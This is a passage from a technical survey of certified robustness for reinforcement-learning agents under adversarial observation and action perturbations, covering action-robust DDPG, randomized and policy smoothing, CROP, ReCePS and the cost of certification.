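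On Atari, WocaR-RL took about 18 hours to train, nearly the same as RADIAL-RL and about half as long as the penalty. Under the PA-AD attack with a budget of three grey levels, WocaR-RL had the highest score in all four games, but it lost most of its reward in two of them. In RoadRunner its score fell from 44,156 to 8,239, compared with 5,516 for the penalty and 1,290 for RADIAL-RL. In Freeway it fell from 31.2 to 12.3.

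### When the attacker perturbs actions

If the attacker changes the action directly, the designer knows exactly which actions are possible and doesn't need to find the set A(s). Liang and colleagues point out that WocaR-RL can use that known set without any bounds on the network. Kim and Shibuya use a similar shortcut in a method designed only for perturbed actions.

In their model, the agent chooses a, the attacker chooses ā, and the environment receives the mixture

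(1 − α)a + αā.

If each motor command lies between −1 and 1 and α is 0.1, the attacker can shift a command by at most 0.2.

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019) trains two DDPG networks for the mixture model, one for the agent and one for the adversary. The method, AR-DDPG, takes several gradient steps for the agent and then one for the adversary. Updating the adversary less often saves time, but the adversary then falls further behind the agent, and the agent becomes less robust.

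*Accelerating Action-Robust Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient via Parallel Optimization* (Kim and Shibuya, 2026) removes the adversary network. Its method, EAR-DDPG, uses the critic that DDPG already learns to search for the adversarial action ā that gives the mixed action the lowest Q-value in the current state. It tries only the corners of the action range, where every command is either −1 or 1. Hopper has three motors, so there are 2³ = 8 corners, and the critic can evaluate them all in parallel. The critic learns from mixed actions, so its values include the effect of later attacks.

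The method relies on the approximation that the worst ā is always a corner. If α is small, the possible mixtures are close together and the critic is roughly linear or quadratic over them. A linear function is always lowest at a corner. The quadratic case applies when the mixture is already at a peak of the critic, where the slope is zero. Kim and Shibuya treat the function there as convex, but convexity doesn't support their conclusion, since x² is convex and, between −1 and 1, is lowest at 0 rather than at either end. The argument works if the function is concave, as one would expect near a peak. With a larger α or a more irregular critic, the lowest point may lie elsewhere.

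On Hopper, 1,000 training steps took 3.69 seconds with EAR-DDPG. This was 44 per cent less time than the 6.54 seconds AR-DDPG took with equal numbers of agent and adversary updates. With ten agent updates for each adversary update, AR-DDPG took 3.67 seconds. But the number of corners doubles with each additional motor. A humanoid robot with 17 motors would have 131,072 corners, and evaluating that many at each state could cancel the time saved.

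Kim and Shibuya measured robustness by changing the mass of Hopper's body to between 0.1 and 2.1 times its normal value. They present the rewards as heat maps and give no averages. On these maps, EAR-DDPG performed about as well as AR-DDPG with equal updates. They did not test either agent against a trained adversary, so the results don't show how much reward EAR-DDPG keeps under the worst-case action attacks it trains for.

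## How randomized smoothing replaces the search with sampling

Gradient searches, relaxations and trained adversaries all estimate how the worst observation in B(s) would affect the agent. Randomized smoothing instead changes the policy so that its behaviour under random noise limits the effect of any small perturbation. The simplest case is a single decision in a single state.

### Smoothed probabilities

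Take an agent with a list of actions, and add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of its observation. Let

pₐ(s) = P( the agent chooses a on seeing s + δ ), where δ ~ N(0, σ²I).

The smoothed policy takes the action with the largest pₐ(s). In practice, it runs the original network on many noisy copies of the observation and counts how often the network chooses each action.

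If an attacker moves the observation from s to ŝ, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. When ŝ is close to s compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the votes can't change much, however irregular the network is. To make this exact, write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal number is below z. Its inverse Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations: 0 for 50 per cent, 1.28 for 90 per cent and 2.33 for 99 per cent. On this scale, multiplied by σ, a smoothed probability changes by at most the ℓ2 distance moved:

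| σΦ⁻¹(pₐ(ŝ)) − σΦ⁻¹(pₐ(s)) | ≤ ‖ŝ − s‖₂.

Let p₁ be the probability of the leading action and p₂ that of the runner-up. Moving the observation by a distance d lowers σΦ⁻¹(p₁) by at most d and raises σΦ⁻¹(p₂) by at most d. The leader therefore stays ahead as long as 2d is smaller than the gap between them, which gives the certified radius

R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ].

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved this result for image classifiers in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. If σ is 0.1 and the agent chooses one of its two actions on 90 per cent of noisy copies and the other on 10 per cent, the radius is 0.05 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.128.

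### Covering the ball without visiting it

The inequality comes from finding the network that would lose the most votes. Suppose an agent chooses action a on 90 per cent of noisy copies of s, and an attacker then moves the observation a distance d. This moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. The vote for a falls most if the agent chooses a on the observations that become rarest after the move, which are those furthest behind the cloud. The worst possible network therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement, and chooses a on the near side and another action on the far side.

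For that network, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from s. Moving the observation a distance d towards the boundary reduces this gap by d/σ standard deviations, so the vote for a falls to Φ(1.28 − d/σ). For the same d, the vote can't fall further in any other network that starts with a 90 per cent vote.

This is still a worst-case problem, but the worst case is now over all possible networks, and it has an exact analytical solution. The solution depends only on d, not on the direction, so it applies to every point in the ball without the agent having to try any of them.

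Suppose an agent with a single sensor turns left when the reading is below 0.128 and right otherwise. At a reading of 0 with σ = 0.1, it votes left 90 per cent of the time, and the formula gives a radius of 0.128, which is exactly the distance to the boundary. Doubling σ lowers the vote to 74 per cent and leaves the radius unchanged. For any network that starts at 90 per cent, doubling σ therefore increases the radius only if the vote stays above 74 per cent. The example also shows why the formula can't be improved without more information about the network. Cohen and colleagues prove that for any perturbation longer than R, some network with the same vote probabilities changes its decision.

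The noisy copies lie far outside the ball. On an 84 × 84 frame, noise with σ = 0.1 has an ℓ2 norm of about 0.1 × 84 = 8.4, roughly 65 times the ball's radius of 0.128.

The argument uses only the network's votes, so the designer can treat the network as a black box, whereas a relaxation needs a bound for every kind of layer. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) likewise notes that the certificate depends only on the smoothed probability and the perturbation set. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) compares smoothing with networks whose architecture limits how fast their output can change. Smoothing imposes a similar limit through noise, and that limit depends only on σ. Because smoothing does not depend on the network's architecture, Cohen and colleagues could use a much larger network than other certified methods could handle at the time. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs,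 their classifier was both correct and certified against perturbations of ℓ2 norm 0.5 on 49 per cent of images.

But the vote has to include every noisy copy. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) gives an example with σ = 1 in which the agent discards the copies on which it is unsure, and 57.6 per cent of the remaining votes are for one label. The formula then gives a radius of 0.19, but the decision changes at a distance of 0.10. The radius is too large because the formula doesn't account for the change in the number of discarded copies when the observation moves. Including the discarded copies in the total corrects the radius to 0.10. The guarantee still holds if a step alters the noisy copies without discarding any, as a network that removes noise does.

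### Sampling error

Nobody can compute pₐ(s) exactly for a neural network, so the agent estimates it from m samples. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, allow for the error with Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least 1 − α, the true probability is no lower than the observed share of votes minus

Δ = √( ln(1/α) / 2m ).

Before calculating the radius, the method subtracts a margin Δ from the leading action's share of the samples and adds it to the runner-up's. With 100 samples and α = 0.05, Δ is 0.122. Shares of 90 and 10 per cent become 77.8 and 22.2 per cent, and the radius falls from 0.128 to 0.076.

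*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) describes the Clopper–Pearson bound as a common choice for classifiers. It uses exact binomial probabilities and is tighter. The table gives the radius for the same two-action example under both bounds.

| Samples | Radius with Hoeffding | Radius with Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.076 | 0.098 |
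| 1,000 | 0.109 | 0.119 |
| 10,000 | 0.121 | 0.125 |
| Exact probabilities | 0.128 | 0.128 |

Neither bound depends on the dimension of the observation. The samples estimate a single probability, like tosses of a biased coin, so 100 samples are as informative for a frame of 7,056 pixels as for four sensor readings. A larger network makes each sample slower to compute but doesn't require more samples.

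Certifying a larger radius requires more samples. Even if all 100 samples give the same action, they can't show that its probability is 1. With Hoeffding's inequality and σ = 0.1, they certify a radius of only 0.116. Cohen and colleagues estimate that certifying a radius of 4σ with 99.9 per cent confidence takes roughly 10⁵ unanimous samples, and their formula gives about 218,000.

"Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing" (Cohen et al., 2019) uses a first batch of 100 samples to guess the leading class and a fresh batch of 100,000 to estimate its probability. Certifying an ImageNet image this way took 110 seconds, while making a prediction without a certificate took 100 samples and 0.15 seconds. A designer could similarly have an agent choose actions by a vote over a few samples during play, and use many more samples in advance to certify selected states.

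The error rate α applies to each certificate separately. In a two-action game with 2,500 decisions and α = 0.05, up to 125 radii could be too large on average. Dividing α by 2,500 gives 95 per cent confidence that none of the radii is too large. In the example, this reduces the Hoeffding radius from 0.076 to 0.043 with 100 samples, but only from 0.121 to 0.116 with 10,000.

Lin and colleagues' method runs the network once, treats most of it as linear near the input, and calculates an approximate distribution for its outputs under noise. It then samples from that distribution, which takes far less computation than running the network again for each sample. Certification was nearly ten times faster on standard image datasets and up to 494 times faster on small devices. Lin and colleagues argue that the guarantee still holds, but the confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the approximate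 distribution, not the error of the approximation. The linear approximation also assumes small noise, and a noise vector of length 8.4 may not be small enough.

### Averaging Q-values or counting votes

The inequality for smoothed probabilities holds for the noise-average of any function with values between 0 and 1, not only for votes. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, use this to certify DQN agents. Their smoothed policy averages each action's Q-value over the noisy observations and takes the action with the highest average, Q̃(s, a). If all Q-values lie between Vmin and Vmax, rescaling them to between 0 and 1 gives

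R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂) ], with qᵢ = (Q̃(s, aᵢ) − Vmin) / (Vmax − Vmin),

where a₁ is the best action and a₂ the second best.

A classifier's probabilities always lie between 0 and 1, but the range of a Q-network is unknown, so Wu and colleagues estimate it from a large set of states. The radius depends heavily on the assumed range. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the two averages are 3 and −3, with σ = 0.1, 100 samples and α = 0.05. The radius is 0.007 if the assumed range is −10 to 10, and 0.086 if it is −3.5 to 3.5. Sampling error accounts for part of the difference, because Δ grows in proportion to the range, but even exact averages would give radii of 0.039 and 0.147.

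Sun and colleagues add that if the true range is wider than the estimate, the radius may be too large. This objection doesn't apply if the agent clips every Q-value to the estimated range before averaging, as Wu and colleagues do. The certificate then holds for the policy that averages the clipped values, although clipping may change which action ranks highest.

Sun and colleagues use votes instead. Each noisy copy contributes 1 to the action with the highest Q-value and 0 to the others, so the range is known. But voting doesn't account for how much the Q-values differ. For example, if action A's Q-value is higher by 1 on 60 per cent of noisy copies and action B's is higher by 10 on the other 40 per cent, voting selects A, while averaging selects B, whose mean Q-value is 3.4 higher. A certificate for either choice shows only that the choice is stable.

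In Wu and colleagues' tests, the best noise level depended on the game. Freeway agents tolerated noise with σ as high as 1, while for most Pong agents the suitable range was 0.01 to 0.03. More noise increased the certified radius in Freeway for agents trained with RADIAL-RL or the penalty on changes in the policy, but hardly at all for ordinary agents. RADIAL-RL gave the largest radii in Freeway, and the relaxation version of the penalty gave the largest in Pong. So even when a designer adds smoothing only after training, the certificate may still depend on earlier worst-case training.

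Sun and colleagues' S-DQN agents use a network that removes noise from the observation before it reaches the Q-network. Their best version, built on a RADIAL-RL agent, had certified radii of 0.104 in Pong, 0.113 in Freeway and 0.058 in RoadRunner. A version built on an ordinary DQN agent reached 0.062, 0.077 and 0.050, so robust training beforehand isn't essential if something else makes the agent less sensitive to noise.

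The best results are close to the most that 100 samples can certify. A unanimous vote would certify 0.116 at the noise level used for Pong and Freeway (σ = 0.1) and 0.058 at the level used for RoadRunner (σ = 0.05). Larger certificates at these noise levels would require more samples, because the votes are already nearly unanimous.

When Sun and colleagues averaged the Q-values of a RADIAL-RL agent, the radius was 0 in all three games. That agent had no noise-removing network, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of voting. They also used 100 samples, while Wu and colleagues used 10,000.

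### Median smoothing for continuous actions

A motor torque will usually change slightly under attack, so no radius can guarantee that it stays the same. Sun and colleagues therefore bound how much it can change. Their smoothed policy, S-PPO, runs the policy network on noisy copies of the observation and takes the median of each part of the action. A few extreme outputs barely affect a median, so the method works well with few samples.

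The bound follows from the same inequality. For any torque y, the probability that the network's output is below y under noise is a smoothed probability, so an attack can change it only by a limited amount. If the attack has an ℓ2 norm of at most ε, the median under attack lies between two percentiles of the outputs without an attack:

Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ).

With σ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If the torques under noise follow a normal distribution with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.1, the median stays between 0.25 and 0.35. Allowing for sampling error with 100 samples and α = 0.05 widens the bound to the 21st and 79th percentiles, or about 0.22 to 0.38.

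This bound needs no assumed range, but it is narrow only if the network's outputs vary little under noise. Sun and colleagues measure its width by dividing half the distance between the upper and lower bounds on the whole action by ε. On Walker2d, this was 5.0 for an ordinary PPO agent with smoothing added after training, and 1.1 for an S-PPO agent that also used WocaR-RL. An attack with ε = 0.1 could therefore move the first agent's action up to about 0.5 from the midpoint of its bounds, and the second's up to about 0.11.

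(They write that S-PPO agents had narrower bounds than agents smoothed only after training. On Walker2d this isn't true of the RADIAL version, which scored 8.7 with S-PPO and 8.0 without it.)

### Which policy the certificate protects

All these certificates apply only to the smoothed policy. The original network may still change its action after a much smaller perturbation, so the agent has to add noise whenever it acts, which can lower its clean reward.

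The certificates also apply to a vote over unlimited samples, while a real agent votes with a finite number. In the two-action example with a radius of 0.128, an attack of size 0.12 can reduce the leading action's probability from 90 to 53 per cent. That action is still ahead, as the certificate guarantees, but a vote of 100 samples would pick the other one about one time in four. Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstains when a vote is too close, but an agent in the middle of a game has to act, so the designer needs either more samples at each decision or a safety margin inside the certified radius.

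Each certificate covers one decision. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) shows that the proof does not directly extend to a whole episode, because an attacker can adapt each perturbation to what happened earlier.

### From ℓ2 to ℓ∞

The guarantee holds in the ℓ2 norm, while most attacks and relaxations in this field use ℓ∞. If an attacker changes every one of d coordinates by ε, the perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of ε√d. An ℓ2 radius of R therefore covers an ℓ∞ budget of only

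ε = R/√d.

For an 84 × 84 frame, √d is 84, so S-DQN's ℓ2 radius of 0.104 in Pong covers an ℓ∞ budget of 0.104/84 = 0.00124, or about 0.3/255. This is less than a third of the 1/255 budget for which relaxations certified nearly every action in several games. Covering 1/255 would take an ℓ2 radius of 0.33. Certifying that radius with 100 samples would require noise with σ = 0.28 even if the vote were unanimous, nearly three times the level used in Pong.

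*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that changing the noise can't remove the factor √d, as long as the noise is drawn independently for each coordinate from the same symmetric, continuous distribution. For example, if a network decides by adding up all the pixels, an attack that raises every pixel by ε moves the sum by εd, while the noise typically moves it by only σ√d. An ε of around σ/√d is therefore enough to change the decision. Normal noise already achieves a radius of this order. Uniform noise does worse, because when the noise on each pixel is uniform between −b and b, the certified ℓ∞ radius is less than 2b/d. On an 84 × 84 frame, that limit is only 0.07/255 even when b is 1, the whole range of a pixel.

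*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) extends the limit to any noise distribution that protects every possible classifier. For a fixed ℓ∞ budget, the noise variance on 99 per cent of pixels must grow at least in proportion to d, so the noise overwhelms large enough images. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for every smoothing method that uses only the probability of a correct answer.

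These results limit what a certificate can prove about all networks with the same votes, so a particular agent may still resist much larger ℓ∞ attacks. The results also matter less if σ can grow with the resolution, and Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images remain recognisable under stronger noise. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 image gives a 56 × 56 image with a quarter of the noise, so the larger image can tolerate four times the noise, which cancels the fourfold increase in √d. This probably helps less with game frames, because an important object such as the ball in Pong may cover only a few pixels.

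Recent work on image classifiers eases the limit. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) uses a different noise level for each pixel, so that unimportant pixels can receive more noise. At large radii, this raised certified accuracy by up to 182.6 per cent over earlier methods. If σ rises from 0.1 to 0.5 on half the pixels of a frame and the votes stay the same, the ℓ2 form of the paper's guarantee covers an ℓ∞ budget 39 per cent larger. But the budget still shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

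Another way forward is to use more information about the network than its votes, as *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* suggests. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) obtains tighter certificates by including a limit on how fast the network's output can change near the input. The designer then has to establish that limit for the particular network, so the method no longer treats the network as a black box.

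## Guarantees on the total reward of a smoothed policy

A certificate for one decision protects only that action, but an attacker wants to lower the reward of the whole episode. As with certificates from relaxation, one uncertified step leaves the total reward without a guarantee. An attack at that step may lead the agent to a state that the original run never visited, and every decision from then on needs its own certificate. With m possible actions at each of n uncertified steps, there are again about mⁿ trajectories to check.

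Many of those trajectories may earn the same reward, because the choice of action matters little at many steps. Policy smoothing, the method of Kumar and colleagues, therefore bounds only the total reward and does not limit changes to individual actions.

### An attacker who waits

Suppose first that the attacker had to fix every perturbation before the episode began. The noise from all the steps would form one long, normally distributed vector, and the attack would shift it by a fixed amount. The proof for a single decision would then apply, with the result of the episode in place of the vote.

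A real attacker can choose the second perturbation after seeing the agent's first action, which reveals something about the noise the agent drew. For example, it could add 0.1 to the second sensor reading if the first noisy reading was high and subtract 0.1 if it was low. Half of the distribution of possible noisy readings then shifts up and the other half shifts down, which changes its shape. The one-decision proof compares two distributions of the same shape, so it doesn't cover this attack.

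### Policy smoothing

The agent adds newly sampled Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to each observation and acts on the result. It doesn't vote or average over several noisy copies, so a decision takes hardly more computation than it would without the noise. The noise makes the agent's actions random, so its total reward is random too.

The attacker has a budget B for the whole episode. If eₜ is the perturbation at step t, then

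√( ‖e₁‖₂² + ‖e₂‖₂² + … ) ≤ B.

The attacker can divide the total perturbation budget B among the steps of an episode in any way. With B = 0.5, a perturbation of 0.3 at one step leaves √(0.5² − 0.3²) = 0.4 for the rest of the episode.

Let p be the probability that the agent wins when nobody attacks it. Kumar and colleagues prove that under any attack within the budget, including one that adapts to earlier noise,

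P(win) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ ).

If p = 0.95 and B = σ, the guarantee is Φ(1.645 − 1), or about 0.74. It falls to 0.36 at B = 2σ and to 0.09 at B = 3σ.

The classical Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies the outcome whose probability an attack lowers most. Kumar and colleagues prove an adaptive version of it, which removes the attacker's ability to adapt in four steps:

1. An attacker who acts at random is no stronger than one who doesn't, because some fixed sequence of its random choices does at least as much harm as the average.
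2. An attacker with budget left over can spend it at the last step without weakening the worst case.
3. Take the last two steps at which the attacker acts, and hold everything before them fixed. The noise in those two steps is normal, and the worst-case outcome has a flat boundary, as in the one-decision proof. Only the combined length of the two perturbations matters, so the attacker may as well spend both at the earlier step.
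4. Repeating step 3 moves the whole budget to the first observation, where the attacker has nothing to adapt to.

Using the whole attack budget on the first frame would be a poor attack in most games. The proof shows only that no attack in any game can do more harm than this one does in the worst possible game. In that game, the policy makes a single decision, based on whether one noisy coordinate is above a threshold, and the attack reaches the bound exactly. A better guarantee therefore requires an assumption about the game or the policy.

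### From winning to expected reward

In many games, the total reward can be more than 1. If rewards come in whole points, the expected total is the sum of the probabilities of earning at least 1 point, at least 2 points and so on, and the bound applies to each probability. Suppose an agent earns at least 1, 2 and 3 points with probabilities 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80, for an expected reward of 2.74. With B = σ, the probabilities can fall no lower than 0.91, 0.74 and 0.44, so the expected reward is at least 2.09. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) uses a similar construction, under the same kind of total budget, for agents trained to have a larger certified radius.

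The probabilities have to be estimated from sampled episodes. For each certificate, Kumar and colleagues ran 10,000 noisy episodes without an attacker and allowed for sampling error at 95 per cent confidence. The same episodes can be used for every value of B, because B appears only in the formula. Even if the agent won all 10,000, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on p would be 0.9997, and the guaranteed probability of winning would fall to one half at B = 3.43σ. Ten times as many episodes would extend this only to about 4σ.

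They tested four tasks, with noise during training as well as in use:

- In Cart-pole, the agent earns 1 for each step it keeps the pole up, to a maximum of 200.
- In Mountain Car, which has continuous actions, it earns 1 if the car reaches its destination within 999 steps.
- Freeway runs in hard mode and stops after 250 steps.
- One-round Pong ends at the first point, typically after about 100 steps, and pays 1 for a win.

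The Atari versions randomly repeat some of the agent's actions. Otherwise an agent could memorise a winning sequence of actions and ignore the screen, so attacks on its observations would have no effect.

For comparison, Kumar and colleagues attacked ordinary agents with a method suited to a total budget. It perturbs an observation only when the resulting action has a Q-value well below the best one, and stops as soon as the action changes, which saves budget for later. In Pong and Cart-pole, the ordinary agents' average reward under this attack was lower than the smoothed agents' guaranteed reward under every attack.

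The smoothed agents did much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed. The certificates may be loose for these games, or the attack may have been weak. A smoothed agent is hard to attack because it acts on a single noise draw that the attacker can't predict, although the attacker can raise a bad action's average Q-value over many draws.

### Long episodes

The method failed on a full game of Pong, which lasts until one side has 21 points. The smoothed agent's guarantee was no longer better than the ordinary agent's reward under attack.

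Suppose a match has 25 independent rounds, and the agent wins each with probability 0.95. If the attacker spends σ on every round, the total budget is B = σ√25 = 5σ. The bound for a single round guarantees that the agent still wins each round with probability at least 0.74. The bound for the whole match must also hold for games in which one perturbation affects all later rewards, so with B = 5σ it guarantees a probability of only 0.0004 of winning any particular round. Rounds of Pong are nearly independent, since only the paddle positions and the ball's momentum carry over, but the certificate does not use this.

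The same square root appears when the attacker has a per-step budget. Spending ε at each of H steps uses a total of

B = ε√H,

which is 50ε for an episode of 2,500 steps. With σ = 0.1, policy smoothing keeps a 0.95 chance of winning above 0.74 for a per-step budget of 0.01 over 100 steps, but only 0.002 over 2,500 steps. At the same noise level, the one-decision certificates of Sun and colleagues in Pong covered 0.104.

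Guarantees are even harder to obtain for per-pixel budgets. Changing every pixel of an 84 × 84 frame by one grey level produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.33, and the norm over 2,500 such frames together is 16.5. Keeping the 0.74 guarantee would require noise with σ = 16.5 on pixels whose values range from 0 to 1.

### Sampling episodes or searching a tree

Wu and colleagues' CROP framework certifies total reward in two ways. One of them, global smoothing, resembles policy smoothing in that the agent adds one noise draw per step and the designer samples whole episodes. Global smoothing gives two bounds for a per-step budget ε.

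The expectation bound is

mean reward − (Jmax − Jmin) · √(2/π) · ε√H/σ,

where Jmin and Jmax are the lowest and highest possible total rewards. For a game that pays 0 or 1, with a mean of 0.95 and ε√H = σ, it guarantees 0.15, compared with 0.74 from policy smoothing. The constant √(2/π) is twice as large as it needs to be, but halving it would raise the guarantee only to 0.55. The bound is loose because it assumes that the mean always falls at the fastest possible rate.

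The percentile bound is much tighter. It applies median smoothing to the total reward, so the median under attack is no lower than this percentile of the reward without an attack:

Φ( −ε√H/σ ).

When ε√H = σ, this is the 16th percentile, and when ε√H = 2σ, it is the 2nd. The designer finds the value by sorting the sampled rewards and allowing for sampling error. Wu and colleagues' proof assumes the perturbations are fixed in advance. Kumar and colleagues' lemma extends the percentile bound to adaptive attackers, because the lemma applies to any outcome, including "the reward is at most y".

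Local smoothing deals with the mⁿ trajectories directly. The agent averages its Q-values over noise at every step, as in the previous section, but each state gets a list of radii instead of one. Under an attack smaller than the k-th radius, the agent can only choose one of the k actions with the highest average Q-values. For example, if three actions have rescaled average Q-values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 and σ is 0.1, the first two radii are 0.029 and 0.068. An attack of size 0.05 could make the agent choose the second action but not the third.

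The search starts with ε = 0, where only one trajectory is possible. It then raises ε to the smallest radius found so far, adds the branch this allows, and follows that branch to the end of the game. The lowest reward in the tree is a lower bound for the current ε. Pruning and remembering visited states reduce the work, but the tree can still grow exponentially.

The tree search avoids the factor √H, and its guarantee covers the reward itself, not only its mean or median. But it works only in a deterministic environment, so it couldn't certify the Atari games with randomly repeated actions. It also needs many noisy copies of every state. With 10,000 copies, one trajectory of 250 steps takes 2.5 million runs of the network, the same number as 10,000 episodes of policy smoothing at that length, and each branch of the tree requires additional runs.

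In Freeway, the tree search's lower bound equalled the reward under a PGD attack over a wide range of budgets, so the bound could not have been higher for those budgets. RADIAL-RL agents had the best guarantees in that game. In Pong, the search gave useful guarantees only for small σ and small budgets. Some agents that earned the same reward under PGD had very different guarantees.

### A convex programme over trajectories

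*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) replaces the list of reward thresholds with a single optimisation problem. Let P be the probability distribution of whole trajectories without an attack, and Q the distribution under some attack. A divergence D(Q‖P) measures how far Q is from P, and a budget on the perturbations keeps it at or below a limit c. The method finds the lowest expected reward over every distribution within that limit, including those that no attack could produce.

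This problem is convex, but it has infinitely many unknowns. Its dual has only two, ν > 0 and η:

max over ν, η of ν · ( η − E[ f\*(η + c − J/ν) ] ).

Here J is the total reward of an unattacked noisy episode, and the function f\* depends on the choice of divergence. Any permitted values of ν and η give a valid lower bound, even if they aren't optimal. Mu and colleagues use 1,000 episodes to choose ν and η, then 10,000 new ones to estimate the expectation with 99 per cent confidence.

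For ℓ2 budgets, they report higher guarantees than policy smoothing gives on Cart-pole and Freeway, especially for large budgets in Freeway. The advantage shrank as σ grew. They argue that policy smoothing loses information by dividing the reward into thresholds.

That can't explain an advantage when there is a threshold at every possible reward. A one-step game can have the same distribution of rewards as the real game, with a reward that falls as one noisy coordinate rises. In this one-step game, an attack of size B lowers the expected reward exactly to the policy-smoothing bound. Without an attack, the two games have the same reward distribution, so a method that uses only the rewards of unattacked episodes can't validly guarantee more than this bound for the real game. Any real gain must come from thresholds that were too coarse or from a better allowance for sampling error.

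The dual must also be computed with the lowest reward the game can give, because an attack might turn a very rare failure into a common one. Using the lowest reward among the sampled episodes instead can raise the guarantee, but the result is invalid: an agent that won every sampled episode could receive a near-perfect guarantee for any attack budget.

*ReCePS* also covers ℓ1 budgets, where the absolute values of all the changes add up to at most ε. Its guarantee uses the total variation distance, which an attack of size ε = σ can raise to 0.38, so it ensures only that a winning probability of 0.95 stays at or above 0.57. But a perturbation's ℓ2 norm is never larger than its ℓ1 norm, so the stronger policy-smoothing guarantee of 0.74 also holds for this budget. (*ReCePS* misprints the formula for the total variation distance, and its 2026 extension gives the correct one.)

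The extension to actions adds a new defence, against an attacker who can change a limited number of actions. The agent protects itself by sometimes taking an action other than the one it prefers. If a Cart-pole agent does this 30 per cent of the time, swapping its two actions at one step makes any outcome at most 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.3 times as likely. An agent that normally fails in 5 per cent of episodes would then fail in at most about 12 per cent after one swap and 27 per cent after two. Mu and colleagues bound the expected reward using the Rényi divergence, which measures such ratios.

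### Risk-averse objectives

An average can hide rare disasters. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* applies the convex programme to

(1/β) · log E[ exp(βJ) ], with β < 0,

which gives low rewards more weight as β becomes more negative. Take an agent that earns 10 with probability 0.95 and 0 otherwise. Its mean reward is 9.5, but with β = −0.5 its risk-averse value is only 5.8. If an attack with B = σ lowers the probability to 0.74, the mean falls to 7.4 and the risk-averse value to 2.7.

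The paper assumes that the attacker perturbs only the first observation. The adaptive lemma justifies this for ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets, the only ones the paper tests. However, the paper states its method for every ℓp norm with finite p, and the assumption can fail when p is above 2. Under an ℓ4 budget of ε, for instance, an attacker can change one coordinate by ε, or one coordinate at each of 16 steps by ε/2. The second attack has twice the ℓ2 norm, so it can do more harm.

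In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, guarantees rose as the β used in training went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. This pattern may be explained by a machine-replacement problem in which the agent sees how worn a machine is and decides when to repair it. A repair costs 2, and letting the machine reach the last stage of wear costs 5. Risk-averse agents repair earlier, so a slightly wrong reading is less likely to make them miss a necessary repair, but extremely risk-averse agents pay for too many repairs.

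The gains at large budgets are hard to interpret. The Lunar Lander tests used σ = 0.05 and budgets up to 1, or 20σ. Even 10,000 successful landings in a row would guarantee a success rate of only 0.5 per cent at a budget of 0.3. At larger budgets, a valid guarantee is close to the lowest possible reward, and differences between agents may reflect only how bad their worst sampled episodes were.

### The cost of a certificate

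Mu and colleagues report that *ReCePS* took 0.016 seconds per budget on Cart-pole, compared with 0.039 for policy smoothing. On Freeway, both took about 0.03 seconds. Running the episodes takes far longer, so these times can't include it. The next table multiplies Kumar and colleagues' time per episode by 10,000 and compares the result with their training times on the same type of graphics processor. The ranges cover the smallest and largest noise levels.

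| Task | Training | 10,000 episodes, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, five frames | 16 minutes | 22–33 minutes |
| Mountain Car | 38 minutes | 1.9–2.5 hours |
| One-round Pong | 11.1 hours | 1.1–1.3 hours |
| Freeway | 14.2 hours | 3.8 hours |
| Full Pong | 12.0 hours | 10.6–12.9 hours |

Smoothing therefore moves part of the computation from training to certification. On the two small control tasks, certifying an agent takes longer than training it. The episodes are independent, so a designer can run them in parallel. Each finished policy needs only one set of episodes, whereas worst-case training repeats its search at every update. But any later change to the policy or the noise level requires a new set. The certificate also applies only to the environment that produced the episodes, so certifying a physical robot without relying on a simulator would require running the robot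 itself, for about 56 hours if each episode lasted 20 seconds.

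## Training and running smoothed policies

A smoothed agent acts on noisy observations and may perform badly if it was trained only on clean ones, so training usually has to include the noise too. If the agent also chooses each action by a vote over many noisy copies of the observation, every decision it makes in deployment takes more computation.

### Adding noise only after training

Sun and colleagues took DQN agents trained on clean frames and added noise only when the agents played, with σ = 0.1 in Pong and Freeway and 0.05 in RoadRunner. They averaged the rewards over the three games on a scale where an ordinary DQN agent without noise scores 1. Noise reduced this agent's clean reward to 0.42. Robust training beforehand didn't help, as the clean reward fell from 0.95 to 0.35 for agents trained with a penalty on changes in the policy, from 0.93 to 0.31 for RADIAL-RL agents, and from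 0.87 to 0.25 for WocaR-RL agents.

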